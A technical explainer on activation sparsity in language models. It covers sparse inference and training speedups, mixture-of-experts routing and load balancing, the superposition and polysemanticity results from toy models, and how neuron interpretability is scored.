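| Model | Inference speed | Energy per token at inference | Training speed | Peak training memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | +17.0% | −11.8% | −1.5% | −19.2% |
| 1B | +18.1% | −14.6% | +7.1% | −25.5% |
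| 1.5B | +18.8% | −15.0% | +11.6% | −28.1% |
| 2B | +20.5% | −17.0% | +21.9% | +22.3% |

The sparse 2B model used more memory because Cetin and colleagues trained it with more tokens on the GPU at once. This probably also explains part of its larger gain in training speed, so the trend with model size is less clear than it looks in the table. The model's energy use fell by about 17%, from 7.85 to 6.51 millijoules per token. The time per token fell by about the same percentage, so nearly all of the energy saving came from finishing sooner.

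These gains are small for models with so few active neurons. When Cetin and colleagues used their strongest penalty on the 1.5B model, less than one neuron per layer was active on average, but inference was only about 30% faster. The up and down projections took almost no time in this sparse model, so they must have taken only about a quarter of the dense model's running time. They contain about 45% of the weights in each block, so skipping them would make the block 1.8 times as fast if running time were proportional to the number of weights used. The actual saving is much smaller because GPUs do dense multiplication so efficiently.

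Slightly lower sparsity removed most of the benefit. In the 1.5B models, inference was about 18% faster with 99.5% of neurons silent, but only 1.9% faster with 98% silent. At 84%, the level that the ReLU model reached without a penalty, the sparse software was slower than the dense software. On this GPU, the sparse software seems to break even when roughly 2% of neurons are active, and few models are that sparse without a penalty.

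Training speedups also depended on the chip. They were larger on Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 than on the H100. Dense multiplications took about twice as long on the RTX PRO 6000, and some of the sparse operations ran faster.

#### Saving memory without saving arithmetic

Training software normally stores each layer's activations until it computes the gradients. Zhu and colleagues save memory by storing values only for the active neurons, plus one bit per neuron to record whether it is active. At 90% sparsity, this takes about 2.6 bits per neuron instead of 16. Memory use per token fell by 30% in Nemotron-H-8B and 31% in a small transformer, and training took at most 1% longer at practical text lengths. The layers still do all their usual multiplications, so this method saves memory at much lower sparsity than Cetin and colleagues' software needs to save time.

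### Use in released models

Cetin and colleagues wrote in 2026 that earlier methods for exploiting activation sparsity had not yet been adopted in practice. Most open models use SwiGLU, which produces almost no exact zeros to skip.

Nvidia's Nemotron family is an exception, since Zhu and colleagues list it among the models that use squared ReLU. In Nemotron-H-8B, about 93% of MLP activations are zero. When the model serves a single user, skipping the output vectors of silent neurons could reduce the weights read in an MLP layer to about 54% of the total. In a batch of 32 tokens, however, about 91% of neurons would be needed for at least one token if their activity were independent across tokens. Squared ReLU makes this skipping possible, but its use does not show that Nvidia's own software skips neurons.

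Many large models instead save computation through expert routing, which leaves the GPU with dense blocks to multiply.

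## How does mixture-of-experts routing create sparsity?

A mixture-of-experts layer is sparse because its router selects only a few experts for each token. If it selects 8 of 128 equally large experts, 93.75% of the layer's neurons contribute nothing to that token's output, whatever activation function they use. Some neurons in the selected experts may also be inactive, which makes the layer even sparser.

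### From router scores to the layer's output

The router holds one vector w_j for each expert. It takes the dot product of w_j with the token's vector x and usually applies a softmax, which turns the results into positive scores that add up to 1:

$$s_j=\frac{e^{w_j\cdot x}}{\sum_l e^{w_l\cdot x}}$$

The layer then runs the K experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs:

$$y=\sum_{j\in\text{top }K} r_j\,E_j(x)$$

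E_j(x) is the output of expert j and r_j is its routing weight. Models differ in whether the softmax that turns scores into weights covers all the experts or only some of them (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026, *The Expert Strikes Back*).

Suppose a layer has four experts, K is 2, and the dot products are 2, 1, 0 and −1. The softmax gives scores of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, so experts 1 and 2 run. If the model rescales their scores to add up to 1, the output is 0.73 E₁(x) + 0.27 E₂(x).

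*Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) describes the variant used in DeepSeek-V3, a large open model. This variant applies a sigmoid to each dot product, so one expert's score does not depend on the others'. It also has a shared expert that runs on every token.

### One very wide MLP

An expert is itself a small MLP, so its output is a sum over neurons. Write h_ji for the value of neuron i in expert j and v_ji for its output vector. Moving the routing weight inside the sum gives

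$$y=\sum_j r_j\sum_i h_{ji}(x)\,v_{ji}=\sum_{j,i}\big(r_j\,h_{ji}(x)\big)\,v_{ji}$$

*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) points out that a mixture-of-experts layer is one wide MLP in which each neuron's value is multiplied by its expert's routing weight. That weight is zero for every unselected expert.

In the example above, suppose each expert has two neurons, with values (2, 1) in expert 1 and (3, 0) in expert 2. The wide layer's neuron values are

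$$(1.46,\;0.73,\;0.81,\;0,\;0,\;0,\;0,\;0)$$

The first zero comes from an inactive neuron in a selected expert, and the last four come from routing. A more realistic layer has 128 experts with 768 neurons each, or 98,304 neurons in total. If the router selects eight experts, at most 6,144 neurons are active.

The formula is exact, but whether a neuron in this wide MLP fires depends not only on its own input vectors, as in an ordinary MLP, but also on how its expert's score compares with the other experts' scores. A neuron may match the token very well and still contribute nothing because the router did not select its expert. A zero from routing is therefore weaker evidence than a zero from ReLU that a neuron is irrelevant to a token.

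### Why these zeros are easier to skip

A router chooses experts before the model computes any neurons, so it avoids the full gate projection that limits a ReLU-gated MLP to a threefold speedup. In the layer with 98,304 neurons, the router needs 128 dot products, while a full gate would need 98,304. The layer does about 6.3% of the arithmetic of a dense layer of the same width.

Routing also works better with many tokens at once. If 4,096 tokens each select 8 of 128 experts, each expert receives 256 tokens on average. The software can gather these tokens and multiply them by the expert's weights as one dense block, without a separate list of active neurons for each token.

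Even in smaller batches, different tokens use different weights. If the router assigned 32 tokens to experts independently and evenly, together they would use about 87% of the experts, so the GPU would read most of the layer's weights. Every expert must also stay in memory, or in storage that can be read quickly, because the next token may use any of them.

### Silent neurons inside the selected experts

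Experts can themselves be sparse, even after the router has excluded the neurons in other experts. In *Turbo Sparse*, Song, Xie and colleagues (2024) kept only the largest half of the neuron values in each expert of three models with SiLU-type gates: DeepSeek-MoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and Mixtral. Average performance on six tasks fell by about 1% to 2%. The models tolerated zeroing about as well as a dense Llama 2 model did, which suggests that routing had not made their experts denser.

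As with critical sparsity, tolerating this much zeroing does not mean that half the neurons are inactive. The comparison with Llama is more informative because it suggests that routing doesn't eliminate the sparsity found in dense models. Szatkowski and colleagues' result for Qwen3-30B-A3B agrees with this.

After converting Mixtral to dReLU, Song and colleagues could count exact zeros. On average, 85% of the neurons in each expert were inactive, compared with 90% in the converted dense model, Mistral 7B. Mixtral selects two of its eight experts, so the share of a layer's neurons in use is

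$$0.25\times0.15=3.75\%$$

The paper gives this as 3%. To use the extra zeros to speed up inference, Song and colleagues trained a predictor for each expert. The router first selects an expert, and its predictor then selects neurons within it, so this finer sparsity again requires finding scattered zeros.

### Finding experts in a dense model

If neurons in a dense layer tend to fire in groups, it should be possible to turn the layer into a mixture of experts after training. Zhang, Lin and colleagues did this in *MoEfication* (2021) with T5 models that use ReLU. In T5-Large, they divided each layer's 4,096 neurons into 128 groups of 32 without changing any weights.

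Their best method measures how strongly each pair of neurons fires together over the training examples:

$$\text{co-activation}(n,m)=\sum_x h_n(x)\,h_m(x)$$

The links between neurons are based on the product of their activations, which is positive only when both neurons fire. An algorithm then divides the neurons into groups of equal size so that the strongest links fall within groups. For each layer, a small network learns to predict each group's total activation from the token's vector, and the model runs only the groups with the highest predictions.

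Across models and tasks, 10% to 30% of the MLP parameters were enough to keep over 95% of the original performance. Larger models generally needed a smaller share. With a quarter of the neurons selected, T5-Large ran about twice as fast on a CPU but only 1.2 times as fast on a GPU.

Good performance alone does not show that the neurons form meaningful groups. Zhang and colleagues also tried random groups. The results below give T5-Large's accuracy with 20% of its neurons selected. Ideal selection uses the true activations, so it tests the grouping but saves no computation. The "one neuron" method uses the input vector of a randomly chosen neuron in each group as that group's router vector.

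| Groups | Selection | Sentiment | Inference between sentences | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 96.2% | 89.5% | 81.3% |
| Random | Ideal | 95.9% | 87.3% | 80.0% |
| Co-activation | Ideal | 96.3% | 89.1% | 80.8% |
| Random | Learned router | 94.1% | 84.1% | 75.0% |
| Co-activation | Learned router | 95.4% | 87.5% | 79.0% |
| Random | One neuron | 65.9% | 36.3% | 29.2% |
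| Co-activation | One neuron | 85.3% | 68.5% | 54.7% |

With ideal selection, random groups do almost as well as co-activation groups, so most of the saving comes from the layer's sparsity rather than from how its neurons are grouped. Grouping matters more when the model has to predict which groups it needs. Co-activation groups beat random groups by 1.3 to 4.0 points with a learned router, and by 19 to 32 points when one neuron represents its group. The larger gap is better evidence of group structure, because it means that one neuron's input vector helps predict when its neighbours will fire.

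Some of this structure may just reflect how often neurons fire. Two neurons that are active on most tokens will have high co-activation even if they respond to unrelated things, so the method tends to group frequently active neurons together. In a converted T5-Small, some groups were selected for more than 80% of inputs and others for less than 10%. Zhang and colleagues interpret the frequently selected groups as general experts and the rarely selected ones as specialized experts. The results don't fully support their claim that MLP layers are "naturally mixtures of experts", but emergent sparsity does seem to have some group structure.

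### Keeping all the experts in use

Models trained with experts from the start have to use them more evenly than this. An expert that receives more tokens early in training gets more updates and improves, so the router sends it still more tokens, while the others hardly learn. Uneven use also wastes time when the experts are on different GPUs, since the whole layer has to wait for the busiest one.

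Developers therefore add a load-balancing term to the training loss. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017) penalized variation in the number of examples each expert received. The form that later became standard, for N experts, is

$$\text{balance loss}=\alpha N\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j P_j$$

Here f_j is the share of assignments that go to expert j, P_j is its average softmax score, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With four experts and one selected per token, N times the sum is 1 when routing is perfectly even. If one expert has 70% of both the assignments and the average score, and the others have 10% each, it rises to 4 × (0.49 + 0.03) = 2.08. Because f_j is computed from counts, it has no gradient, so training reduces the loss by pushing down each expert's score in proportion to f_j.

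#### Balance within a batch or across the data

Balancing can prevent experts from specializing, depending on which tokens the software counts. Training software often calculates f_j separately for each micro-batch, the few sequences that one GPU processes at a time. If a micro-batch contains only code, the loss pushes the router to spread that code over all the experts, so no expert can specialize in code.

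Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, fixed this by adding up expert-selection counts across GPUs. In a model with 3.4 billion parameters, counting over 512 sequences instead of 2 lowered perplexity from 7.38 to 7.20. Experts also began to favour particular domains. With micro-batch balancing, no expert's selection frequency exceeded 0.15 on code or mathematics, but with the combined counts, many exceeded 0.2 on mathematics.

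A larger count is also less noisy, which could have explained the improvement. To check this, Qiu and colleagues counted only a random sample of tokens from the whole batch, no larger than a micro-batch. In a shorter training run, perplexity was 8.04 with this sample, 8.04 with the full batch and 8.17 with a micro-batch. The improvement therefore came almost entirely from counting a wider variety of tokens.

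Global balancing slows training because the load can still be uneven at any one moment. The slowdown was 5.8% for a 43-billion-parameter model. Adding a very weak micro-batch penalty reduced it to 2.6%, with little loss in quality.

#### Balancing with a bias

*Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) avoids adding a term to the loss. It gives each expert a bias b_j, which the router adds to the score when selecting experts but leaves out of the routing weight. After each training step, the bias changes by a fixed amount u:

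$$b_j\leftarrow b_j+u\,\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\frac{1}{N}-f_j\right)$$

An expert with too few tokens becomes easier to select, and one with too many becomes harder to select. In the earlier example, with scores of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, if the second expert has a bias of −0.1 and the third has a bias of +0.1, their selection scores become 0.14 and 0.19, so the third expert replaces the second. Its weight, before any rescaling, is still based on its original score of 0.09.

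According to *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026), Qwen3 uses the global balance loss, while DeepSeek-V3 uses biases, which give experts "maximum freedom to specialize". That freedom still depends on which tokens are counted to update the biases. When Qiu and colleagues used only four sequences for each update, perplexity was 8.52, worse than with the ordinary loss. With 512 sequences, perplexity was 8.08, close to the 8.04 of the global loss.

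Hou and Yurtsever (2026), in *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control*, measured how much each method reduces specialization. They continued training OLMoE-1B-7B, an open model with 64 experts, and calculated how much information the choice of expert gives about which of seven domains a token came from. This measure is 0 if every domain uses the experts in the same proportions, and 1.95 if the choice of expert is always enough to identify the domain. Before the continued training, the model scored 0.141.

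| Balancing method | Busiest expert, mixed data | Domain information, mixed data | Busiest expert, code only | Domain information, code only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 × fair share | 0.146 | 6.8 × fair share | 0.137 |
| Balance loss, default strength | 1.9 × | 0.135 | 5.3 × | 0.110 |
| Bias | 1.3 × | 0.145 | 1.5 × | 0.074 |

On mixed data, the bias improved balance while barely reducing specialization. On code alone, it removed about half of the domain information. The balance loss kept more domain information there only because it left the load so uneven. When Hou and Yurtsever made that loss 40 times stronger, it kept less domain information than the bias did and still balanced the load less well. Setting the biases to zero after training on code restored the domain information to 0.110 and lowered perplexity, but most of the imbalance returned.

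*Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* (2026) proves that perfectly balanced routing can coexist with strongly specialized experts. For instance, eight experts could each handle one of eight equally common topics. But real topics are not equally common, and every token in a batch about one topic would go to the same expert. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) observes that the model may need uneven specialization even though the hardware needs an even load.

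### Why experts became smaller and more numerous

The fraction of experts that are active has fallen from a quarter in Mixtral to about 6% in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The table also includes two models that the Qwen team trained for load-balancing experiments. The table's expert counts exclude shared experts, and the two experimental models have four of these per layer.

| Model | Experts selected | Active-expert fraction | Total parameters | Active parameters |
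|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2 of 8 | 25% | 47B | 13B |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 8 of 64 | 12.5% | 7B | 1B |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 6.25% | 30B | 3B |
| Qwen experimental, 15B | 4 of 160 | 2.5% | 15B | 2.5B |
| Qwen experimental, 43B | 4 of 160 | 2.5% | 43B | 6.6B |

The fraction of parameters that are active is higher than the fraction of experts that are active, because every token also uses attention, word embeddings and any shared experts. In the 15B model, the router selects 2.5% of the experts, but about 17% of all parameters are active. The fraction of active experts alone therefore overstates how much computation a model saves.

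Mixture-of-experts models have moved toward using more experts and activating fewer of them. Herbst and colleagues attribute this to scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and computation. Adding experts gives a model more parameters while the computation per token stays nearly the same.

Smaller experts also let the router match the selected neurons to the token more closely, because it has more combinations to choose from. A layer that selects 2 of 16 experts can combine them in 120 ways. If each expert is split into four and the router selects 8 of 64, the layer has the same number of neurons and activates the same share of them, but there are about 4.4 billion possible combinations. Zhang and colleagues faced a trade-off over size when they chose groups of 32 neurons. Larger groups included more neurons that the token did not need, while smaller groups required more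 computation for routing.

Load is also harder to balance across more experts. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) found that, with bias-based balancing, the busiest expert's load relative to the average rose sharply as the number of experts increased.

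## Why might sparser activations give neurons a single meaning, and why might they not?

Sparse activity could give neurons clearer meanings because, when few neurons fire, each has to convey more about the token. If the layer also has many neurons, each feature may get its own. Small networks trained on artificial data can learn this arrangement when neurons outnumber features. But a neuron can fire rarely and still respond to several unrelated features, and training sometimes favours such neurons.

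### The case for one feature per neuron

Suppose a layer has four neurons and has to represent four features. Each feature could have its own neuron, or each could be spread over all four neurons, using values of 0.5 and −0.5 arranged so that the four patterns are at right angles. The features don't interfere with each other in either code, so the next layer can read them equally well from both. But a feature with its own neuron activates one neuron with a value of 1, while a spread-out feature activates all four, with absolute values that add up to 2. An L1 penalty on the activations therefore favours one feature per neuron, and so does a limit on how many neurons can fire.

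Sparsity can give neurons a single meaning only if the layer is wide enough. With a fifth feature, some of the directions must overlap, as *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) notes for a similar network. The features then interfere unless the layer leaves one out. Width alone is not enough either, because without some pressure towards sparse activity, a wide layer can still spread each feature over many neurons.

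Elhage and colleagues found that adding an L1 penalty to the hidden activations of their toy networks removed superposition but increased the loss. They interpret the penalty as eliminating features below a certain importance. Some of the gain in clarity therefore comes from representing fewer features.

A wider layer could keep those features, but in an ordinary model every extra neuron adds computation. Elhage and colleagues argue that the constraint is computation rather than the number of neurons. A neuron for German text does not have to run on French text, so a model that skips it can have many more neurons for the same computation. They give mixture-of-experts models as an example. Their argument is the main reason to hope that sparsity adopted to save computation might also make neurons easier to interpret.

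### Rare features make sharing cheaper

Unlike activation sparsity, which is a property of the model, feature sparsity is a property of the data. Elhage and colleagues guess that their names appear less than once in a million tokens, and those names would be just as rare whatever activation function a model used. Superposition works best with rare features, so feature sparsity can work against the single-meaning neurons that people hope sparse activations will produce.

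Feature sparsity and neuron sparsity may also vary differently across a model's layers. *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (Deng, Tao and Benton, 2023) found evidence that a language model's activations are close to sparse sums of feature directions, and that these sums are sparsest in the first and last layers. Neurons in Li and colleagues' models tended to be least sparse in those layers, but the studies used different models and methods, so the comparison is only weak evidence.

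#### Two features in one dimension

The toy model of Elhage and colleagues shows why rarity matters. Its input x is a list of n features. Each feature is absent with probability S and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to reconstruct it:

$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b)$$

Column W_i of the matrix W is the direction that represents feature i. The loss is the squared reconstruction error, weighted by an importance I_i for each feature. For inputs that contain a single feature at full strength, it is

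$$\sum_i I_i\big(1-\mathrm{ReLU}(\lVert W_i\rVert^2+b_i)\big)^2+\sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_j\cdot W_i+b_j)^2$$

The sum over i measures the loss from representing features weakly or not at all, and the sum over pairs measures the loss from interference. If two directions point away from each other, their dot product is negative and the ReLU removes the interference.

Take two equally important features and a single hidden number, and let p be the probability that a feature is present. The network could represent one feature and always guess the average for the other. Or it could represent both, with weights of 1 and −1. The ReLU then recovers either feature perfectly when it occurs alone, and errors arise only when both occur together. The expected losses are

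$$\text{drop one: }\frac{p}{3}-\frac{p^2}{4},\qquad \text{share: }\frac{p^2}{3}$$

If both features are always present, dropping one gives an error of 0.083 and sharing gives an error of 0.333. If each is present 10% of the time, the errors are 0.031 and 0.003, respectively. Sharing is better whenever each is present less than about 57% of the time.

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) studies the same trade-off in a simpler model. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, describe an explicit threshold in that model. The most important features get a whole dimension each, and the least important get none. Those in between can share dimensions if their kurtosis, a measure of how much a variable's spread comes from rare large values, is above 3. If a feature is nonzero with probability p, and is then equally likely to be 1 or −1, its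 kurtosis is 1/p, so it can share a dimension when p is below 1/3.

#### Sparser and more polysemantic at once

The hidden numbers in this toy model have no activation function, so they are not neurons. Elhage and colleagues therefore added a ReLU to the hidden layer and trained networks with five neurons and ten features of varying importance. The table describes the networks with the lowest loss out of 1,000 trained in each setting. The ranges are approximate.

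| How often each feature is present | What the five neurons represent |
|---|---|
| 50% or more | Five features, with one neuron each |
| 20% to 50% | Three features with one neuron each, and three that share the other two neurons |
| 5% to 8% | Eight features, with every neuron shared |
| 4% or less | Ten features, each represented by a pair of neurons |

Five neurons form ten pairs. If a different pair represents each feature, every neuron helps represent four features. When each feature is active on 4% of inputs, such a neuron fires on about 15% of them. In the top row, each neuron represents one feature and fires on at least 50% of inputs. Making the features rarer therefore made the neurons both sparser and more polysemantic.

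Neurons also became more polysemantic as features became rarer in networks that had to compute something. When 40 neurons had to calculate the absolute values of 100 features, every neuron served a single feature if features were present 30% of the time, but all the neurons were highly polysemantic if features were present only 0.1% of the time.

These experiments show that a low firing rate is poor evidence that a neuron has a single meaning. However, they changed the data and let the neurons adapt, so they do not show what happens when an engineer makes neurons sparser on the same data. The result with the L1 penalty suggests that features can become more separate in that case.

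### A rarely active neuron can have many meanings

A neuron that fires on 1% of tokens might represent one feature that occurs on 1% of tokens, or ten unrelated features that each occur on 0.1% and never together. The neuron is equally sparse in both cases, but in the second, each feature accounts for only a tenth of its firings, so a perfect description of one feature would miss the other 90%.

A neuron's firing rate limits the total frequency of the features it responds to but does little to limit their number. A neuron that fires on 1% of tokens could respond to 10,000 features if each occurred once in a million tokens.

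A penalty on activity does not necessarily separate these features. If activations are equally strong, ten neurons that each fire on 0.1% of tokens incur the same L1 penalty as one neuron that fires on 1% and nine that never fire. The dead neurons in Cetin and colleagues' models show that a sparse model does not always use its spare neurons.

When features occur together, merging them into one neuron can reduce the sparsity penalty, because one neuron fires instead of two. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) similarly concludes from a mathematical model that frequent co-occurrence leads to polysemantic units in sparse autoencoders, which have to reconstruct activations accurately with few active units. Features that occur together are often related, though, so these units may be easier to describe than a neuron that mixes unrelated features.

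#### Why training may favour a mixed neuron

Bricken and colleagues initially expected that they could build a model without polysemantic neurons by making its activations sparse enough, though the model would perform much worse. They changed their minds after finding that models with only one active neuron at a time still had polysemantic neurons. Superposition can't explain this, because it requires several neurons to be active together.

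Their explanation uses a single neuron that either fires or does not. The text contains four equally common features, A, B, C and D. Exactly one is present at a time, and each determines a different next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly when A is present and has to guess between three tokens otherwise. If it fires on A and B, the model always has to guess between two. The cross-entropy losses are

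$$\tfrac34\ln 3\approx 0.82\quad\text{(A only)},\qquad \ln 2\approx 0.69\quad\text{(A and B)}$$

The polysemantic neuron gives lower loss because it provides some information about every token, while the monosemantic neuron provides perfect information about a quarter of the tokens and very little about the rest.

If the model minimized the squared error of its predicted probabilities instead of cross-entropy, the loss would be 0.5 for both neurons. Bricken and colleagues note that squared error can make monosemantic and polysemantic solutions equally good, or even favour monosemantic ones. Many toy models use squared error, but language models are trained with cross-entropy.

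The example also depends on the model having fewer neurons than features. With four neurons, each feature could have its own neuron and the model could predict every token perfectly. Bricken and colleagues conclude that changes to the architecture can't make a language model fully monosemantic. That is plausible if a language model always has more useful features than neurons, but sparsity might still make many of the neurons monosemantic.

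### Features as combinations of neurons

A layer can represent far more features if each one corresponds to a combination of neurons. With N neurons and k neurons per feature, the number of possible combinations is

$$\binom{N}{k}=\frac{N!}{k!\,(N-k)!}$$

With one neuron per feature, a layer of T5-Base can represent 3,072 features. If each feature used a different pair of neurons, the layer could represent about 4.7 million, and with groups of three, about 4.8 billion. The layer would still be very sparse, because each feature would activate only two or three neurons. But if the layer used every pair, each neuron would help represent 3,071 features.

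Most of these combinations are unusable if many features occur together. Suppose one feature activates neurons 1 and 2, and another activates neurons 3 and 4. Together they activate all four neurons, but so would a feature that activates neurons 1 and 3 together with one that activates neurons 2 and 4. The next layer can't distinguish between these two pairs of features.

The number of features present at once therefore matters more than the total number. Shi and colleagues review a result about a single linear map that has to read any combination of up to q features, out of d possible ones, within a fixed error. A layer can do this with a width of about

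$$q^2\log d$$

Because the width depends on the logarithm of d, a somewhat wider layer can hold far more features, provided that few are present on each token. A model that saved neurons this way could represent rare features that it would otherwise have to leave out. A loss that depends only on prediction quality does not penalize such a code.

Whether a network learns to share neurons among features seems to depend on the loss. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim in which a network with 50 neurons had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. With a squared-error loss, the network handled half the features and ignored the rest. With a fourth-power loss, which penalizes large errors more heavily, it learned to represent each feature with 5 to 7 neurons and used each neuron for 10 to 12 features. If a feature activates only the neurons that represent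 it, almost 90% of the layer is inactive when one feature is present, even though every neuron has several meanings.

To check that the network used this code, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one feature's activation pattern to the neurons of another. In every pair they tested, the network's strongest output changed to the other feature. Cross-entropy also penalizes large errors heavily, because the loss grows without limit as the probability of the correct token approaches zero. It may therefore lead language models to learn similar codes, though this experiment did not test that.

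### Polysemantic neurons by accident

Neurons can also become polysemantic even when a layer has enough of them to give every feature its own. Lecomte and colleagues call this *incidental polysemanticity* in their 2023 report of the same name. They trained a network to reconstruct inputs that each contained exactly one feature. The network had at least as many neurons as there were features, and an L1 penalty made its activations sparse.

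The penalty creates a competition between neurons. Write W_ik for the weight between feature i and neuron k, and λ for the strength of the penalty. Leaving out interference and constant factors, the size of the weight changes at the rate

$$\frac{d|W_{ik}|}{dt}=\left(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2\right)|W_{ik}|-\lambda$$

The upward push is proportional to the weight, while the downward push is the same for every weight. If ‖W_i‖² is 0.9 and λ is 0.01, a weight of 0.2 grows at a rate of 0.01, while a weight of 0.05 shrinks at a rate of 0.005. As the feature's total weight approaches 1, a weight must be larger to keep growing, until usually only one neuron remains. This is most likely to be the neuron that had the largest weight at the start, when the weights were random.

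Two unrelated features can therefore end up on the same neuron by chance. The probability that they start with the same strongest neuron is 1/m. In half of these collisions, the two weights have the same sign, so the features interfere and training pushes at least one of them off the neuron. In the other half, the signs are opposite. One feature makes the neuron positive and the other makes it negative, and the output ReLU removes any interference, so nothing drives them apart. Since there are about n²/2 pairs of features, the expected number of polysemantic neurons is

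$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}\times\frac{1}{2m}\approx\frac{n^2}{4m}$$

With 256 features, the formula predicts 64 polysemantic neurons in a layer of 256 and 4 in a layer of 4,096. Lecomte and colleagues trained networks across this range and found the formula fairly accurate. The expected number falls below one only when the layer has more than 16,000 neurons. Removing polysemantic neurons by widening a layer could therefore require far more neurons than there are features.

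It is unclear how much of this applies to language models. Two features can share a hidden neuron in this network without interfering because the neuron can be negative. A ReLU neuron can't be negative, but a neuron in a gated MLP can, because its up projection may have either sign. The experiment also never presents two features together. If two features on the same neuron did occur together, they would partly cancel out, and training would tend to separate them to reduce the resulting error. Lecomte and colleagues reply that most unrelated features rarely occur together in practice.

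They also acknowledge that L1 penalties on activations are uncommon, but a later version of their paper, *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, reports that noise in the neurons can have the same effect. Noise is also one of the proposed causes of emergent sparsity, so ordinary training might produce accidental sharing without any penalty.

Because these collisions depend on the random starting weights, they may be reversible. Lecomte and colleagues suggest copying a polysemantic neuron, halving the output weights of both copies, adding a little noise and continuing to train. Each copy might then keep one of the features, but the researchers had not tested this.

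### Training toy networks to be monosemantic

In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) provide the most encouraging evidence that neurons can have single meanings without hurting performance. They compressed 512 features into 64 numbers with a fixed random matrix and trained networks with one hidden layer to recover the features. On average, 8 features were present at a time. Most of the networks had 1,024 hidden neurons, twice the number of features.

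They measured how much a neuron's strongest feature dominated its responses. If h_i(F_j) is the activation of neuron i when only feature j is present, then the measure is

$$r_i=\frac{\max_j h_i(F_j)}{\sum_j \max(0,h_i(F_j))}$$

Jermyn and colleagues counted a neuron as monosemantic only if it scored above 0.999 on their measure. A neuron that responds with strength 1 to one feature and 0.1 to another scores 0.91.

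Networks trained with different learning rates reached the same loss but had very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had one monosemantic neuron each and 5 had two. The other 4 had neurons that scored between 0.9 and 0.999. At low learning rates, many neurons were polysemantic and responded to most features. This fits the evidence from Andriushchenko and colleagues that large learning rates lead to sparser activity.

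The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, which filter out weak interference. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started every bias near −1, which silenced the whole layer, and let the biases decay towards zero until neurons began to fire. This produced mostly monosemantic networks across a range of learning rates, without raising the loss. The best network trained with an L1 penalty was about as monosemantic but had a slightly higher loss.

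#### How width affects the result

Wider networks had more monosemantic neurons. Networks that started with negative biases had a slightly higher loss than the others when they had between 256 and 512 neurons, and a slightly lower loss when they had more than 512. This supports the idea that width and sparsity are both needed, since the more monosemantic solution had the lower loss only when neurons outnumbered features.

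However, extra width required more computation. When Jermyn and colleagues removed random connections to reduce it, the loss rose so much that dense networks performed better for the same amount of computation. Even the most monosemantic networks still had about 65 highly polysemantic neurons, close to the number of inputs.

In these experiments, neurons became more polysemantic as features became more common, the opposite of what Elhage and colleagues found. Almost no monosemantic neurons remained when about 128 features were present at a time. This is probably because the inputs were already compressed. The network can't recover 128 features individually from 64 numbers, however many neurons it has. In the networks of Elhage and colleagues, there were too few neurons, and rare features could share them more easily.

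Language models differ from these networks in ways that make monosemantic neurons less likely. Nobody knows how many features a language model would need to separate, and the argument about cross-entropy does not apply to the squared-error loss that Jermyn and colleagues used. Their results show that a network can have several equally good solutions, so the details of training might still lead to neurons with single meanings even if sparsity does not guarantee them.

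### Predictions about real models

Both views can explain why some rarely active neurons seem to have a single meaning. They predict different results when researchers vary sparsity or width, or examine a neuron's weaker activations.

| Test | If sparsity separates features | If it mainly makes neurons fire less |
|---|---|---|
| Train matched models with fewer and fewer active neurons | A growing share of neurons fit one description | Neurons fire less often but remain as mixed as before |
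| Add neurons while keeping the number of active ones fixed | Mixed neurons split into neurons with one feature each | Most neurons stay mixed, and some new ones may never fire |
| Describe a neuron from its strongest activations, then check the weaker ones | The description still fits | The weaker activations come from other features |
| Predict a feature from its single best neuron | One neuron is nearly as accurate as many | Accurate prediction requires a combination of neurons |

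Weaker activations are an important test of whether a neuron has a single meaning, because a neuron that responds to several features can look monosemantic in its strongest activations. In some of the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, many neurons had a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for others. Nearly all of such a neuron's strongest activations would come from the feature with the large weight, so a researcher who looked only at those would miss the other features.

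If some neurons still mix features, retraining the model from different random weights could help identify the cause. The groupings should change from run to run if features share neurons by accident, but they should tend to recur if training merges features because they occur together.

Comparisons of sparse and dense models also have to account for loss. A sparse model might have clearer neurons only because it doesn't represent rare features, as seems to have happened with the L1 penalty in the toy networks. If sparsity separates features, a sparse model's neurons should be easier to describe than a dense model's even when both models predict text equally well.

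## How is a neuron's interpretability scored, and can sparsity inflate the score?

Researchers mostly score a neuron's interpretability in one of two ways. Automated interpretability tests whether a written description of the neuron predicts where it fires. K-sparse probing tests whether one neuron, or a few, can detect a concept that the researcher chose in advance. Making a neuron fire less often can raise its automated interpretability score even if it keeps several unrelated meanings. Widening a layer can raise the probing score because it gives the researcher more neurons to choose from.

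### Describing a neuron and testing the description

A typical automated test has three steps, which Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, applied to the learned directions of SAEs:

1. Collect up to 15 passages on which the unit fires most strongly, and ask a language model to describe what they have in common.
2. Assemble 50 passages on which the unit fires, at various strengths, and 50 random passages on which it is silent.
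3. Give a language model only the description and ask which of the 100 passages activate the unit.

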